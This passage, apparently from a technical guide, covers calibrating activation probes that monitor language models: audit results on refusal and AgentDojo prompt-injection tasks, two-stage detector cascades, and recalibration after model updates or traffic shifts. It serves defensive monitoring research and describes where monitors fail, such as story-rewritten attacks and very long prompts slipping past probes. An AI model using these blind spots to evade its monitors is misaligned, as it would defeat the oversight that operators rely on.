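The small calibration set probably explains part of the shortfall on high-stakes inputs. With 69 negatives, a 5% budget allows only the highest score as the threshold, and the resulting FPR was far below 5%. The threshold for the 10% budget caught 74% of positives on the test, with an FPR of only 2.3%. With more calibration negatives, the monitor might have caught at least that many within the 5% budget.

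The refusal monitor had plenty of negatives, so its misses at the 5% budget mostly reflect overlap between the two groups' scores. The strict choice of rank made more difference at 10%. With a threshold that Gao set without this safety margin, the activation-only version caught 81% of refusals, but its FPR on the test set was 11.4%. The test set also shared 207 of its 969 requests with the training data. On the 762 requests that a stricter check classed as new to the monitor, the joint version caught 71% of refusals at the 5% budget and 77% at the 10% budget, so the shared requests had not created the result.

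The worst failures were on AgentDojo. The monitor that averaged activations over tokens had an AUC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget. These results differ partly because the AUC compares single attempts, while the 38 positives are whole cases. Even so, a monitor that catches none of 38 positives probably has a true TPR below 8%.

The last-token monitor exceeded its false-positive budget on test data that didn't resemble the calibration data. Its bound for the 10% budget was 8.9%, but it flagged 14 of 75 negative cases, or 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the expected number would have been about four, and the chance of 14 or more would have been below 0.2%. The calibration and test cases involved different user tasks, which apparently shifted the scores. At the 5% budget, every attack that the monitors caught came from one of the benchmark's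 applications, a simulated Slack workspace. The text-based comparison monitor had an FPR of 14.3% in Slack and 2.7% overall.

The AgentDojo results also depend heavily on what counts as one case. Gao counted ten attempts as one case to test a system that may retry a task. Of the 82 cases, 31 had both safe and unsafe attempts, and each of these counted as a negative for its safe attempts and a positive for its unsafe ones. When Gao treated each of the ten rounds of attempts as a separate test, only four had enough negatives for a 5% threshold. At 10%, the joint monitor's TPR ranged from 0 to 96% across rounds, so a single round, with so few cases, would have been very weak evidence of how well the monitor works.

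No threshold was chosen for the browser task. Its test set contained 2,237 scored steps, but many came from the same few kinds of request, and its calibration set had only 23 independent negatives, too few even for a 10% false-positive budget.

Gao also tested whether a monitor with a lower AUC could do better at a given FPR budget. On the refusal task, training the activation monitor to maximise the area under the ROC curve up to an FPR of 10% lowered its full AUC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% budget, its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and its FPR on the test data fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Someone choosing between the two versions by AUC would have picked the one that did worse at that budget. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. A similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

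The audit is too limited to show that activation monitors usually fail. Its four tasks weren't a random sample, both agent tasks used a single layer of one small Qwen model, and AgentDojo had only 38 positive cases, short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance. Adding activations to the visible text also raised the TPR for refusals at the 5% budget by 11 percentage points, in addition to the gain on high-stakes inputs described earlier. A team might well want a monitor that catches 72% of positives at an FPR of 2.4%, even though it failed Gao's 80% requirement.

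### A cheap first stage

Few detectors have to make the final decision alone. A probe uses almost no compute, so an operator can run it on all traffic and send only what it flags to a slower, more accurate check.

If the system acts only when both stages flag a prompt, and their errors are independent within each class, their TPRs multiply and so do their FPRs. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of language models in penetration testing, gives an example with a base rate of 5%. The first stage has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, and the second has 85% and 10%. Together they have a TPR of 76.5% and an FPR of 3%, and precision rises from 14% with the first stage alone to 57%. The number of findings that a person has to review falls about fivefold. The survey gives this reduction as fourfold, which is roughly the improvement in precision.

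This arithmetic changes which threshold is best for the probe. Suppose the probe screens a million prompts at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Used alone, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms, too many for a review team to read. Used as a first stage, it sends about 5% of the traffic to a second check. If that check has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the system catches 855 of the 1,000 positives and raises about 500 false alarms, for a precision of 63%. The second check alone would catch 900 positives, but it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and have to run on about twenty times as many prompts.

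The calculation optimistically assumes that the two stages make independent errors. The negatives that a probe flags are often hard ones, which the second check may also misclassify. If its FPR on them were 10% instead of 1%, the system would raise about 5,000 false alarms and its precision would fall to 15%. The researcher should therefore measure the second stage on the prompts that the first stage flags. *Agentic Security* recommends stages that rely on different models or different kinds of evidence, because one model tends to make the same mistakes under two different prompts.

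Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a prompted Gemini model and used two thresholds. The system accepts requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. The probe alone had a weighted test error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had 2.04%. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either alone. One combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

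The error bars on these results are wide. The researchers also drew the cost curves by sweeping thresholds on the test data. They argue that this does little harm with only one parameter to sweep, which is probably right, but the best point on such a curve still benefits from some luck. An attack that gets a low enough score from the probe never reaches Flash, so the combined system misses it. At its ordinary threshold, the probe missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%.

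OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Sol and Terra, the release's two more capable models. Activation classifiers run while the model writes its answer. When they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the text that the user sees, and a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. A false alarm in the first stage therefore makes the user wait briefly. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to recognise conversations about biology or cybersecurity. It runs them alongside an older text classifier and sends a conversation to a reasoning model if any of them flags it. Combining detectors this way can raise the first stage's TPR and FPR but cannot lower either.

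The full system reached a recall (TPR) of 94.8% on biology and 81.6% on cybersecurity, on a test that OpenAI made deliberately difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, revises the cybersecurity figure to 80.6%. Neither account of the monitors' performance gives an FPR, so a reader can't place the system on a ROC curve or estimate how many legitimate users it blocks. The July card acknowledges that the cyber safeguards can hinder harmless users, who can retry on a less capable model.

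### When to recalibrate

A locked threshold is valid for one model and one kind of traffic. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, because the same content produces different activations in different models. Even updating a model can make a probe unreliable.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models and applied the same probes after 12 kinds of update. These included quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision to save memory, and fine-tuning with small sets of added weights. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and training sample.

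| Update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1–3% of cases | none |
| Fine-tuning | 43–54% of cases | 14% of cases |

After an update, a small drop in the AUC can accompany a large drop in the TPR at a low FPR. For probes of high-stakes conversations, the median AUC fell by only 0.014 across all the updates, but the median TPR at an FPR of 1% fell by 12 percentage points. The test sets had at most about 150 negatives, so a single negative could determine that TPR. Duan recomputed the threshold after each update. An operator who kept the old one could do worse, since an update can shift every score without changing the AUC. It therefore makes sense to rank fresh negatives even after quantization, and to retest the whole detector after fine-tuning.

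A probe that degrades after a model update can often be repaired without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of a model and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. Using this map, the original probe recovered at least half of its lost AUC, or returned to above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair. That standard is lenient for a monitor that can allow few false alarms, so the operator still has to set and test a new threshold.

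New traffic can make a threshold unreliable even if the model stays the same, as the AgentDojo result shows. A new prompt format, such as a different system prompt or much longer inputs, can do the same. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe that took maximum scores over tokens flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones. A probe that averaged over tokens flagged only 0.5% of ordinary long prompts but missed 99% of the long attacks, a failure that monitoring false alarms alone would not have revealed.

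The share of traffic that a detector flags gives an early warning without labels. When positives are rare, this share is close to the FPR. If a detector normally flags 1.1% of 100,000 daily prompts and the prompts are independent, chance would seldom move the share by more than about 0.1 percentage points. A jump to 1.5% could mean that the scores have drifted or that attacks have become more common, and someone has to label a sample of the flagged prompts to find out which. A drop deserves the same attention, because a detector that has stopped working may flag fewer prompts. Running a fixed set of known positives through every new model version would reveal this kind of failure.

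Each recalibration with a 95% bound also has up to a 5% chance of setting a threshold whose true FPR exceeds the budget. An operator who recalibrates monthly on fresh negatives therefore has up to a 46% chance of exceeding the budget at least once in a year. Using a 99.5% bound each time would reduce that to about 6%, but a 5% FPR budget would then require at least 104 calibration negatives instead of 59.
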